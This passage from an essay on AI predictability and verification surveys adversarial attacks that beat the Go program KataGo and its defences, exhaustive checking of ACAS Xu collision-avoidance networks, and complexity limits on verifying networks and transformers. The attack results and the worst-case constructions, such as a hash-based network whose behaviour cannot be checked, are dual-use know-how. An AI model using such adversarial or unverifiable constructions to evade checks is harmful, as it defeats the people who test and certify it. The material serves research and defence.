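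The attempts to repair KataGo ran into this problem. From December 2022, its developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. The old adversary then almost stopped winning. But after more training against the new networks, it used a slightly different version of the trick to win 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

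Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. For the second, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, hoping to use up the possible attacks. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in the type of network that earlier programs shared. They trained new adversaries against each finished defence.

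| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, network of December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, network of December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, network of May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
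| Nine rounds | ring, attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The ring attacks differ from each other in ways that hardly matter to a human player, but a defence against one often failed against another.

The defences made new attacks take more computing power, and the drop from 81% to 4% shows that extra search can defeat some attacks. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Still, Go's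 finite number of positions and completely explicit rules did not enable anyone to predict which attack would work next.

### Which standard should "predictable" meet?

One argument for "in principle" as the right standard is that computing resources grow. The time needed to test Dijkstra's multiplier fell from 10,000 years to seven months. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and nobody knew its value until Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw. If "predictable" depended on what people can currently compute, a faster computer could make a system predictable without changing the system itself, which would be odd if predictability is a property of the system. The in-principle standard avoids this problem, and it suits questions like Block's, where the resources needed to build the machine don't matter.

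The opposite view is that feasibility is part of what "predictable" means. To predict something is to have the answer before it happens, and a calculation that would outlast the Sun gives nobody an answer. Aaronson shows how strange the in-principle standard can be with the largest prime known in 2011, 2^43,112,609 − 1. The next prime after it exists, that description picks out exactly one number, and it is easy to write a program that is certain to find it within a number of steps one can state in advance. If that were enough for knowing a number, anyone could break the record by describing the next prime. Mathematicians don't accept this because, Aaronson argues, they have an efficient method for writing out the digits of 2^k − 1 but none that provably finds the next prime efficiently.

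The argument from growing computing resources is weaker than it first appears, because the computation some problems require grows much faster than computing power, as the move from 27-bit to 64-bit multipliers showed. Complexity theorists, who study how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size n, therefore separate polynomial growth, such as n^2, from exponential growth, such as 2^n. Aaronson argues that this is a better dividing line than a particular running time, which depends on current technology, or the difference between finite and infinite, which ignores most of what people care about.

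The line between polynomial and exponential methods doesn't always separate the fast from the slow. As Aaronson notes, a method that takes 1.00000001^n steps is exponential but would in practice be far faster than a polynomial one that takes n^10,000. The line also depends on how the number of steps grows, while someone who wants to predict a particular network needs to know how many steps that network requires. Block saw a related ambiguity in the demand that an intelligent system "avert" the exponential explosion, which could mean avoiding it altogether or only postponing it for long enough. For a gate with 20 switches, postponing it is enough, and going through every input is a good method.

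The two standards give very different results for finite systems. Any system with finitely many inputs and fixed outputs is predictable in principle, including the gate, GPT-3, KataGo and a table filled in by rolling dice. The original claim is therefore true by this standard, but it is no reason to trust a narrow system more than a general one, since both meet the standard.

By the feasibility standard, whether a system is predictable depends on the question and on who is asking. Anyone with a copy of KataGo can find out how its network evaluates a given position. It is much harder to find out whether some weak player can beat it reliably, and for the latest defended versions the answer was unknown until somebody trained another adversary. People deciding whether to rely on a system need the feasibility standard because they need the answer before they switch the system on. Under this standard,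 a system can become predictable without changing, which defenders of "in principle" find odd. For example, the outcome of perfect play in checkers became predictable in 2007, although the rules had not changed.

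## Systems small enough to be checked on every input

Some useful systems can be run on every possible input in seconds. The best-studied example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it issues one of five advisories about another aircraft, called the intruder. The advisories are weak left and weak right (turns at 1.5 degrees per second), strong left and strong right (turns at 3 degrees per second), and "clear of conflict" (no turn needed).

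ACAS Xu was at first very close to a behaviour table. Seven variables describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading relative to one's own, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers picked a limited set of values for each variable and used dynamic programming, which works backwards from later states, to compute a score for every advisory in every combination. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table filled hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping rows where the scores change smoothly left 120 million rows of five scores, or a little over two gigabytes. That was still too much for certified aircraft computers, for which Julian and his colleagues thought anything under 120 megabytes would be small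 enough.

They therefore trained a network to reproduce the scores. A single network took up only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. They divided the work among 45 smaller networks with about the same total size, one for each combination of nine separation times and five previous advisories. Each takes the other five values as inputs and outputs five scores. In simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.45 in 10,000 with the final networks and 1.47 in 10,000 with the table.

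After the compression, the advisories could no longer be checked by looking them up in the table, because the networks only approximate it and also accept all the values between its entries. Five 32-bit inputs have 2^160 combinations, far too many to enumerate. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that even 1.5 million simulated encounters could not prove that a network never gives a faulty advisory, and introduced a verifier that uses the network's equations to search for counterexamples. Proving one property for 41 of the 45 networks took about four and a half days of computing, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four.

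### Rounding the inputs first

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, proposed a much simpler method. If f is the network and q is a function that rounds its inputs to a grid, the aircraft should use f(q(x)) instead of f(x). The method has four steps:

1. Choose a grid that includes the points of the original lookup table.
2. Put the rounding function in front of the network, so that only grid points reach it.
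3. Run the network on every grid point and record the scores.
4. For each property, check the recorded scores at the points that the property covers.

Their grid was as follows.

| Input | Grid values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | unevenly spaced from 0 to 56,000 feet | 32 |
| Bearing of intruder | every 9 degrees | 41 |
| Relative heading of intruder | every 9 degrees | 41 |
| Own speed | 50, 100, 150 or 200 feet per second | 4 |
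| Intruder's speed | 50, 100, 150 or 200 feet per second | 4 |

This gives 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points for one network, with the separation time and previous advisory fixed. The owners of the original training data withheld it for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard adapted an open-source system related to ACAS Xu and trained two networks, both for a separation time of five seconds and a previous advisory of weak right.

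They compared enumeration with ReluVal, a verifier that analyses a network's internal arithmetic. Both were tested on a property from Katz and colleagues, which requires the network to advise a strong left turn when a slow intruder is nearby on the right. The region this property describes contains only 60 grid points.

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 layers of 50 neurons | 7 layers of 100 neurons |
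| Enumeration, all 860,672 points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |
| Enumeration, 60 points | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| ReluVal, same property | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |

ReluVal had to cover every real-valued input in the region, while enumeration had to cover 60 points. Comparing each method's time across the two networks is therefore more informative than comparing the methods directly. Moving from the small network to the large one roughly doubled the time for the full grid but multiplied ReluVal's time by 275. Enumeration only requires running the network, so the total time depends on the number of points and the time per run, however complicated the network is inside. At the large network's speed, one processor core could cover all 35 combinations of separation time and previous advisory in Jia and Rinard's setup in about half a minute.

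Enumeration can also avoid a problem with floating-point arithmetic, the limited-precision arithmetic that computers normally use. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum slightly. A verifier that reasons about exact real numbers may therefore prove a property that the actual program violates. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe how the organisers check a claimed counterexample by running the network in one fixed software version, and warn that a counterexample very close to the boundary of a property may pass or fail depending on numerical details.

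Enumeration records outputs that already contain these errors, so the check is exact for the program that produced those outputs. The program tested must be the one that will fly, run on its own hardware or in an accurate simulation of it. Jia and Rinard took their timings on a workstation with standard software, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the run for the aircraft's computer.

### What the rounding costs

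Katz and colleagues had criticised an earlier method that checked a finite set of points near an input, because the network could behave irregularly between those points. This is a good objection to checking the grid points and then using the original network in the aircraft. It doesn't apply to Jia and Rinard's proposal, because the system in the aircraft rounds each input to a grid point before the network receives it.

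Rounding the inputs makes the aircraft react to an encounter slightly different from the real one. With bearings 9 degrees apart, rounding can be off by 4.5 degrees, which at a distance of 50,000 feet shifts the intruder's assumed position sideways by about 3,900 feet. Using the grid therefore requires showing that such errors are harmless. Jia and Rinard argue that the original table used the same kind of rounding and gave effective advisories in simulation. That is decent evidence, but it is statistical, even though the enumeration is exact, because simulations estimate how often things go wrong and don't cover every encounter.

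Rounding may also lose one of the network's advantages. Julian and colleagues think that their networks sometimes beat the table because they interpolate smoothly between its entries. In one simulated encounter, the networks alerted the aircraft seven seconds earlier than the table did and avoided a near collision. A finer grid would recover some of this advantage but take much longer to check. Making the spacing ten times finer for all five inputs multiplies the number of points by about 100,000, so the large network's run would take a day instead of 0.866 seconds. At a hundred times finer, it would take about 270 years.

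Rounding can leave gaps at the edges of a property, even in a check that looks exhaustive. The property in Jia and Rinard's test covers bearings from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, which include the grid values −0.314 and −0.157. It also covers a reading of −0.395, which rounds to −0.471, outside the range. By their own definition, the check should include every grid point to which a covered reading rounds, but the 60 points they report are only those inside the range. The bearing of −0.471 would add 30 more. The full run evaluates these 30 anyway, so the omission is easy to repair.

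### A complete table and no agreed right answer

Jia and Rinard's large network recommended the same advisory as the lookup table on 98.54% of the grid points, so it differed on about 12,600. Enumeration can list every difference, but it doesn't show which ones matter. Recommending a weak left instead of a strong left may be harmless, while recommending "clear of conflict" when a turn is necessary may not be.

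An average doesn't show where the errors are. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the original 45 networks with ACAS Xu tables. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the entries for "clear of conflict" but only 57% to 70% of the entries that call for a turn. The tables seem to be a later version than the one used in training, so these figures probably understate how well the networks matched the tables they were trained on. Julian and colleagues had found that their single large network preserved 90% to 94% of the turns.

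Not every difference from the table is a mistake. That single network disagreed with its table on about 2% of the rows, yet in simulation it had fewer near collisions, 1.27 per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.55 for the table. Agreement with the table is an exact property and easy to check, but a network that disagrees on some rows can be safer than the table.

Engineers who want exact agreement with the original table can get it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes testing small collision avoidance networks on every input and storing a lookup table for the inputs they get wrong. Boniol and colleagues used no network and instead turned each table into a binary decision diagram, a decision tree that stores identical branches only once. This reduced tables of 944 megabytes each to less than 3 megabytes, keeping the recommended advisory but not the scores. They then checked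 the resulting code on every entry, nearly 90 million per table. Both approaches assume the original table is correct.

The alternative is to write down what a good advisory is without referring to the table. Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties and tested them on the original networks, without rounding. (In their scoring, lower is better.)

| | Situation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
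| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Held on 41 networks, no answer on 4 |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead, flying towards the aircraft | A turn | Held on 42 |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly | A turn | Held on 42 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Held on 1 |
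| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | Held on 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | No answer on 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | Failed on 1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | Held on 1 |
| 10 | Distant intruder | "Clear of conflict" | Held on 1 |

These ten properties leave most of the networks' behaviour unspecified. The last six each apply to only one of the 45 networks. The third applies to 42 networks, but only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying fast in almost exactly the opposite direction. Those conditions cover about one forty-millionth of each network's operating range. The fifth requires one network to advise a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left, but none of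 the ten requires the same network to advise a strong left turn when an intruder approaches from the right.

When a property fails, someone still has to decide whether the network or the property is wrong. Katz and colleagues report that the failures of the second property were later judged acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. They treated the failure of the eighth property as a real fault because the network also disagreed with the table, and they planned to retrain the network.

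Boniol and colleagues report that the tables violate properties 1, 2, 5 and 7. This is weaker evidence against the tables than it sounds, because properties 1 and 2 are about scores, which the diagrams leave out, and properties 5 and 7 failed only after previous advisories they weren't written for. But Boniol and colleagues fairly ask whether the table or the written properties should be the standard when the two conflict. Enumeration finds the rows where they conflict but can't determine which should be the standard.

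A property can also be stated exactly and still be wrong. Jia and Rinard define the ninth property as requiring a strong left, but later say the check looks for a weak right. This is presumably a slip in the text, but a program would check either version just as quickly.

More importantly, none of the ten properties mentions a collision. Each covers one advisory at one moment, whereas safety depends on a sequence of advisories and how the aircraft moves in between. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) checked such sequences. It started from every kind of near collision, defined as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation, and worked backwards in one-second steps to see whether the networks' advisories could have led to it. Positions, speeds and headings were rounded to keep the number of cases finite. The analysis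 also assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system.

Bak and Tran's search usually took less than a minute to find a near collision, and the original networks without rounding had near collisions from the same starting points. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path. Random testing would rarely find such cases, since 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude produced an average of 17. Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes, but they point out that such a proof doesn't carry over to the unrounded networks.

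### When enumeration works

The number of variables is the tightest constraint. If a network also took a second intruder's distance, bearing, heading and speed as inputs, Jia and Rinard's grid would have 215,168 times as many points. Even if the larger input did not slow the network down, running it on all of them would take about two days instead of 0.866 seconds. With a third intruder, it would take nearly 1,300 years. ACAS Xu may have to deal with 30 intruders. Julian and colleagues explain that it scores each one separately and then combines the scores. This keeps the table small, but no single row then contains the final advisory.

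The same thing happens with one intruder if the sensors are uncertain. ACAS Xu then considers several possible states of the encounter, weights them by how likely they are and adds up the weighted scores. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be slightly to the right or slightly to the left. With invented scores, where higher is better as in Julian and colleagues' version, the sum can go like this:

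| Possible position | Strong left | Clear of conflict | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly right | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Slightly left | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 9 | 5 |

Both rows recommend a strong turn, but the system advises no turn. Someone who had checked every row for the property "the aircraft turns when an intruder is close ahead" would have missed this. The check has to include the code that combines the scores, or the property has to restrict the scores tightly enough to rule out such averages.

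Each run also has to be fast. The large network processes about a million points a second, but a model that needed a second per input would take ten days on the same grid. Storing more past outputs would increase the number of inputs to check. ACAS Xu stores only its last advisory, which has five possible values. If it stored the last ten, there would be nearly ten million possible histories instead of five.

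The other two requirements are a grid that someone has justified and a written property that covers what matters. More computing power provides neither of them. Even in aviation, which has a long history of simulation and experts who can say what a good advisory looks like, the ten properties left out collisions.

Even in ACAS Xu, the strongest guarantees apply to the tables rather than the neural networks. Boniol and colleagues describe the tables as certified and say they contain the logic used in operation. In 2018, Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics unprecedented. The 2026 designs aim to make certification easier, either by backing up the network with part of the table, as in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, or by replacing the network with an exact copy of the table's decisions.

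## Why checking without trying every input is hard in the worst case

Enumeration worked for ACAS Xu because five coarse numbers describe an encounter. A network that takes images or text has far too many possible inputs to enumerate, so a guarantee about all of them needs a proof from the weights. For the gate, the weights were enough to prove that it opens whenever x1 is 1 and x3 is 0. If the gate had a thousand more buttons, each with a weight of 1, the same one-line argument would cover all 2^1,001 combinations of the other buttons.

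A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, but it is much less clear that anyone can find such a proof, or a counterexample, for an arbitrary network. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) states the general problem roughly as follows. Given a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs, is there an input that meets the first condition and produces an output that meets the second? To verify a property, one uses the output condition to describe the unacceptable outputs. Any such input is then a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds for every allowed input.

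### Degrees of difficulty

The size of a verification problem is the number of symbols needed to write down the network and the two conditions. Complexity theorists use the following terms:

- A problem is *decidable* if a single procedure answers every case of it correctly in finitely many steps. It is *undecidable* if no such procedure can exist.
- *NP* contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that someone can check in polynomial time.
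- *PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps only in exponential time.
- *NEXPTIME* is like NP, except that the evidence may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be quickly translated into it, so that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Terms like "PSPACE-hard" and "NEXPTIME-complete" are defined the same way for other classes of problems.

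Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is also in NEXPTIME. Computer scientists have proved that no polynomial-time method solves a NEXPTIME-hard problem. Most of them believe the same about NP-complete and PSPACE-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

A counterexample is usually easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it and look at the output. There is no equally simple way to show that a property holds for every input. Most complexity theorists believe that some networks have properties that hold for every input but have no short proof.

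### Turning a logical formula into a network

The best-known NP-complete problem is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "x or y or not z", is true. When each clause has three parts, the problem is called 3SAT. Checking a proposed setting is quick, but n variables have 2^n settings, and every known method takes exponential time on some formulas.

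*Reluplex* translates such formulas into networks. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not z" becomes 1 − z. The clause "x or y or not z" then has the value

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − (1 − z)).

If all three parts are 0, the ReLU receives 1 and the clause has the value 0. If at least one part is 1, the ReLU receives 0 or less and returns 0, so the clause has the value 1.

Sälzer and Lange give an example with four variables and three clauses. With the variables renamed, the clauses are "x or y or not z", "w or x or z" and "not w or not x or z". Adding up their values and simplifying gives

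3 − ReLU(z − x − y) − ReLU(1 − w − x − z) − ReLU(w + x − z − 1).

This is a network with four inputs and three ReLU neurons. Four of its 16 rows are:

| w | x | y | z | x or y or not z | w or x or z | not w or not x or z | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

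The output is 3 exactly when all three clauses are true, which happens in 10 of the 16 rows. In the same way, any formula with m clauses can be turned into a network with m ReLU neurons whose output reaches m exactly when some setting makes the whole formula true. The output therefore never exceeds m − 1 exactly when no setting makes the formula true. Anyone who could quickly check whether this property holds for every such network could quickly solve 3SAT, and with it every other problem in NP.

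All the inputs in this construction are 0 or 1, so the input space is finite, yet verification is still NP-hard. The restriction to 0 and 1 makes this particular question hard. Suppose each input could be any number from 0 to 1. If every variable is one half, then "not z" is one half too, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, every ReLU returns 0 and the output is m. The output could therefore reach m for every formula, and no search would be needed. Similarly, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) note in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that solving a system of linear inequalities takes polynomial time if the unknowns are real numbers, but the problem is NP-complete if some of them must be whole numbers.

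### Real-valued inputs and very simple networks

Katz and colleagues wanted their result to cover networks with real-valued inputs, so they had to exclude values like one half. For each input x, they added neurons that compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε, and required this sum to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange noticed that every input from 0 to 1 passes this test, not only those within ε of 0 or 1, as Katz and colleagues had thought. For example, x = 2ε gives 0. Sälzer and Lange instead used ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

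They also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the short evidence, but a real number can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of whether each ReLU passes its input on or returns 0. Once this list is fixed, the network computes a linear function, and linear programming, a standard method, can quickly find a suitable input or show that none exists.

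With both repairs, verification is NP-complete for networks with ReLU or other piecewise linear activation functions, exact arithmetic, and conditions made up of linear inequalities that must all hold. Sälzer and Lange then found that the problem remains NP-hard for simpler networks. It is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, even if the only condition on the inputs is that each lies between 0 and 1. It is also NP-hard if every weight and added constant in the network is either zero, a single positive value or a single negative value. They doubt that anyone will find a practically relevant class of networks for which the problem is easy.

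Checking is easier when a network has few ReLUs. A network with r ReLUs has at most 2^r of the lists just described, so if r is small, someone can check each list with linear programming. The gate has one ReLU and therefore two lists, even if its buttons could take any real value. Each of the original ACAS Xu networks has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to about 2 × 10^90 lists.

This shortcut needs real-valued inputs. If the inputs must be 0 or 1, even a single neuron can be hard to check. Its weighted sum can equal a given target only if some subset of its weights adds up to that target, and deciding whether such a subset exists is NP-complete when the weights can be large.

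### Networks that compute with few bits

Actual computers store each number in a limited number of bits. Developers often quantise a network, rounding its numbers to an even smaller format, typically 4 to 8 bits, so that it uses fewer computing resources. A quantised network has a finite input space, and its inputs are short enough to serve as evidence, so verification is in NP. Alsmann and colleagues confirm that it is still NP-hard. The numbers in the 3SAT construction are simple enough that rounding doesn't change them.

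An earlier result seemed to show that quantisation makes verification harder. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved that verifying a quantised network is PSPACE-hard for bit-vector properties, which can refer to the individual bits of an output. Their proof starts from formulas such as "for every x there is a y such that…". If a formula has k "for every" variables, those variables have 2^k combinations of values. Henzinger and colleagues packed all the combinations into numbers that are 2^k bits wide, with one bit per combination, so a property that compares two numbers bit by bit covers every combination at once. The problem can still be stated briefly despite these enormous numbers, because a width of 1,048,576 bits takes only seven digits to write.

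Alsmann and colleagues showed that the extra difficulty arises only when the property is a bit-vector property and the bit width is given as a separate number, rather than through a network whose weights are already stored at that width. If either condition fails, the problem is NP-complete. Verifying a finished 8-bit network is therefore NP-complete, no worse than with exact arithmetic. Henzinger and colleagues had pointed out that their properties go beyond the linear inequalities that people mostly use.

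Other kinds of network can be harder to check. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) studies quantised networks whose inputs are graphs, which are sets of points with connections between them.

### Transformers and texts of any length

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens using attention, a mechanism that lets each position draw on information from others. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformers that read a whole text and give one output. Such a transformer accepts a text if the output is 1, and they asked whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. How hard this is to determine depends on the arithmetic, the length of the texts, and the position codes, which are the numbers that mark each token's position.

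| Arithmetic | Texts | Does the transformer accept any text? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, or with precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length | Any length | Undecidable |
| Any that a computer can carry out | At most n tokens | Decidable; NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how one writes n |
| Fixed number of bits, repeating position codes | Any length | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
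| Fixed number of bits, any position codes | Any length | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

The undecidability proof uses a puzzle with square tiles. Given a finite set of tile types, rules about which types may be neighbours, a first tile and a last tile, the task is to decide whether a valid arrangement of any size exists. Rows of tiles can represent the successive states of a computer's memory, so a general method for solving the puzzle could also determine whether any given program ever stops. Turing's 1936 work implies that no such method exists. For each set of tiles, Sälzer and colleagues built a transformer that takes an arrangement as text, uses attention to look up each tile's neighbours, and accepts the text only if the arrangement is valid. Anyone who could always determine whether such a transformer accepts at least one text could solve the puzzle.

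If the transformer uses a fixed number of bits, the question becomes decidable, even with infinitely many possible texts. The transformer can then distinguish only a limited number of situations, so if it accepts an extremely long text, we can cut that text down to at most exponential length without changing the output. It is therefore enough to search texts up to that length.

Language models with a context window belong in the row with at most n tokens. That row lists two classes because the same work can be measured against the length of the window or against the number of digits needed to write that length. A counterexample that fills a million-token window is no longer than the window, but it is exponentially long relative to the seven digits of "1,000,000".

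Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, show how long a counterexample can be without a window. They studied transformers in which each position attends to just one other. With only a few neurons, such a transformer can check that a text consists of blocks numbered 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, where each number is one more than the last. No text with fewer than 16 blocks passes. A more elaborate version gives transformers whose size grows only polynomially with n, while the shortest text they accept has at least 2^(2^n) tokens. For n = 10, this is more than 10^308 tokens. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, which contains NEXPTIME. This holds at fixed precision too.

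A context window excludes such texts, which is a benefit of a finite input space. Limiting the length of the texts, or in many cases the number of bits, turns a question that no procedure can always answer into one that some procedure can. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) found the same pattern for a rival to the transformer. The general problem is undecidable, but two practical restrictions make it decidable. In the hardest cases, though, a decidable question may still be intractable.

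The proofs of undecidability and hardness by Sälzer and colleagues use hardmax, a simplified form of attention that ignores all but the best-matching positions, while language models normally use softmax, which gives every position some weight. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that verification is also undecidable with softmax if precision is unlimited. The results also concern only methods that are both sound and complete, so they don't apply to a method that sometimes gives no answer. According to Sälzer and colleagues, all existing verification methods for transformers are incomplete.

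### A function that nobody can check

Even a complete understanding of each step in a system may not help much in checking it without trying every input. SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, turns any input into 256 bits through a fixed, public series of additions, shifts and logical operations. Computing a hash takes about a microsecond, but nobody knows a much faster way to find an input with a given hash than trying one input after another.

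Suppose a function takes 256 bits and outputs 1 if the SHA-256 hash of its input equals a certain value, which anyone can read in the program, and 0 otherwise. There are about 10^77 inputs, so trying them all to find out whether it ever outputs 1 would take about 4 × 10^60 years at a billion inputs a second.

Suppose the programmer got the value by hashing a secret input. The programmer then knows the answer is yes and can prove it in a microsecond by revealing the input. Other people have the same program, but every test they run gives 0. If the programmer picked the value at random instead, nobody knows the answer. Assuming SHA-256 behaves like a random function, there is about a 37% chance that no input has that hash.

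This function has a known, finite input space and fixed outputs, and the property "the output is always 0" is exact, but we have no feasible way to check it. ReLU neurons can compute "and", "or" and "not" on zeros and ones, so a network with fixed weights can compute the same function. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network, but someone could build one on purpose. Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is hard to reverse, but people believe it is because experts have tried to reverse it for more than two decades without success.

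### Worst case and typical case

These results concern methods that must work on every network, including networks built from awkward formulas or hash functions. They don't show that any particular trained network is hard to check. Someone who thinks that narrow systems are predictable can fairly reply that engineers don't deploy networks built this way. Similarly, people have been proving programs correct for decades, even though no procedure can decide for every program whether it meets its specification.

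Insertion sort, for example, can be proved correct without running it on any list. It takes the items of a list one at a time and puts each in its right place among the items it has already sorted. The sorted part is in order after the first item because it has only one member. If the sorted part is in order after k items, putting the next item in its right place keeps it in order. By induction, the whole list is in order at the end, and this holds for all of the infinitely many possible lists.

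Computers can find some proofs of this kind. In model checking, a program examines every state a system can reach, and early model checkers listed the states one by one. Burch and colleagues (1990), in *Symbolic Model Checking: 10^20 States and Beyond*, stored whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams, the compressed trees that Boniol and colleagues later used for the ACAS Xu tables. For example, 2^63 strings of 64 bits contain an even number of 1s, but a diagram of this set needs only 127 branching points, because at each bit it only has to record whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. This method let Burch and colleagues check a circuit design with more than 10^20 states. Listing those states at a billion a second would take over 3,000 years.

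Some functions need very large diagrams. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the diagram for the middle bit of a product grows exponentially with the length of the numbers being multiplied. The diagrams would therefore be a poor way to check Dijkstra's multiplier, although other proofs can use the fact that a multiplier is built from shifts and additions.

Programs that solve logical formulas are similarly uneven. They routinely solve formulas with millions of clauses when checking chips and software, although the general problem is NP-complete. Yet many of them can fail on a formula with only 420 variables, which states that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes with no two sharing a hole. People see at once that this is false by counting the pigeons and the holes. Resolution, the form of reasoning behind most standard solvers, has no efficient way to count, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that it needs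 exponentially many steps to refute such formulas.

Verifiers for neural networks also do better than the worst case suggests. As Albarghouthi explains, a simple verifier may have to consider both cases of every ReLU, whereas the one in *Reluplex* delays splitting a ReLU into cases for as long as it can. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs, which let it prove properties of networks with 300 ReLUs. Verification still gets harder as trained networks get larger.

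In each of these examples, success depends on whether the system has some regularity that the method can use, and the number of inputs is a poor guide to that. A finite input space is neither necessary nor sufficient, since insertion sort has infinitely many inputs and a short proof, while the hash function has finitely many inputs and no known proof. The reply from typical cases is a good one, but it relies on structure rather than finiteness, so somebody has to show that the network in question has the right kind of structure. A programmer who writes a sorting program knows why it works and can turn that reason into a proof, but training produces weights that do well on examples without supplying such a reason.

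## How bounds on a network are computed, and why they loosen as it grows

A person can calculate limits on a network's outputs without understanding why the network works. A verifier does this by starting with a range for every input and following the network's arithmetic layer by layer. At each step it stores a set that is certain to contain every value the network could produce there from inputs in those ranges. If the final set contains only acceptable outputs, then every input in the starting ranges produces an acceptable output. If the final set also contains unacceptable outputs, the network may be able to produce them, or the stored sets may include values that the network can't produce.

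A method like this is sound, because its guarantees are never false, but it may not be complete, because it can end without an answer. Much verification research is about making the stored sets smaller without requiring too much computation.

### Intervals

The simplest method, interval propagation, stores only a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, it uses the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the lowest value. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero. The method takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

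Suppose that, in the gate with a weight of −2 on its hold switch, each of the two buttons can have any value from 0 to 1. When the hold switch is 1, the sum x1 + x2 − 2x3 lies in [−2, 0], the range from −2 to 0 inclusive. The ReLU therefore returns 0, so this one calculation shows that the gate stays shut for all of the infinitely many button settings.

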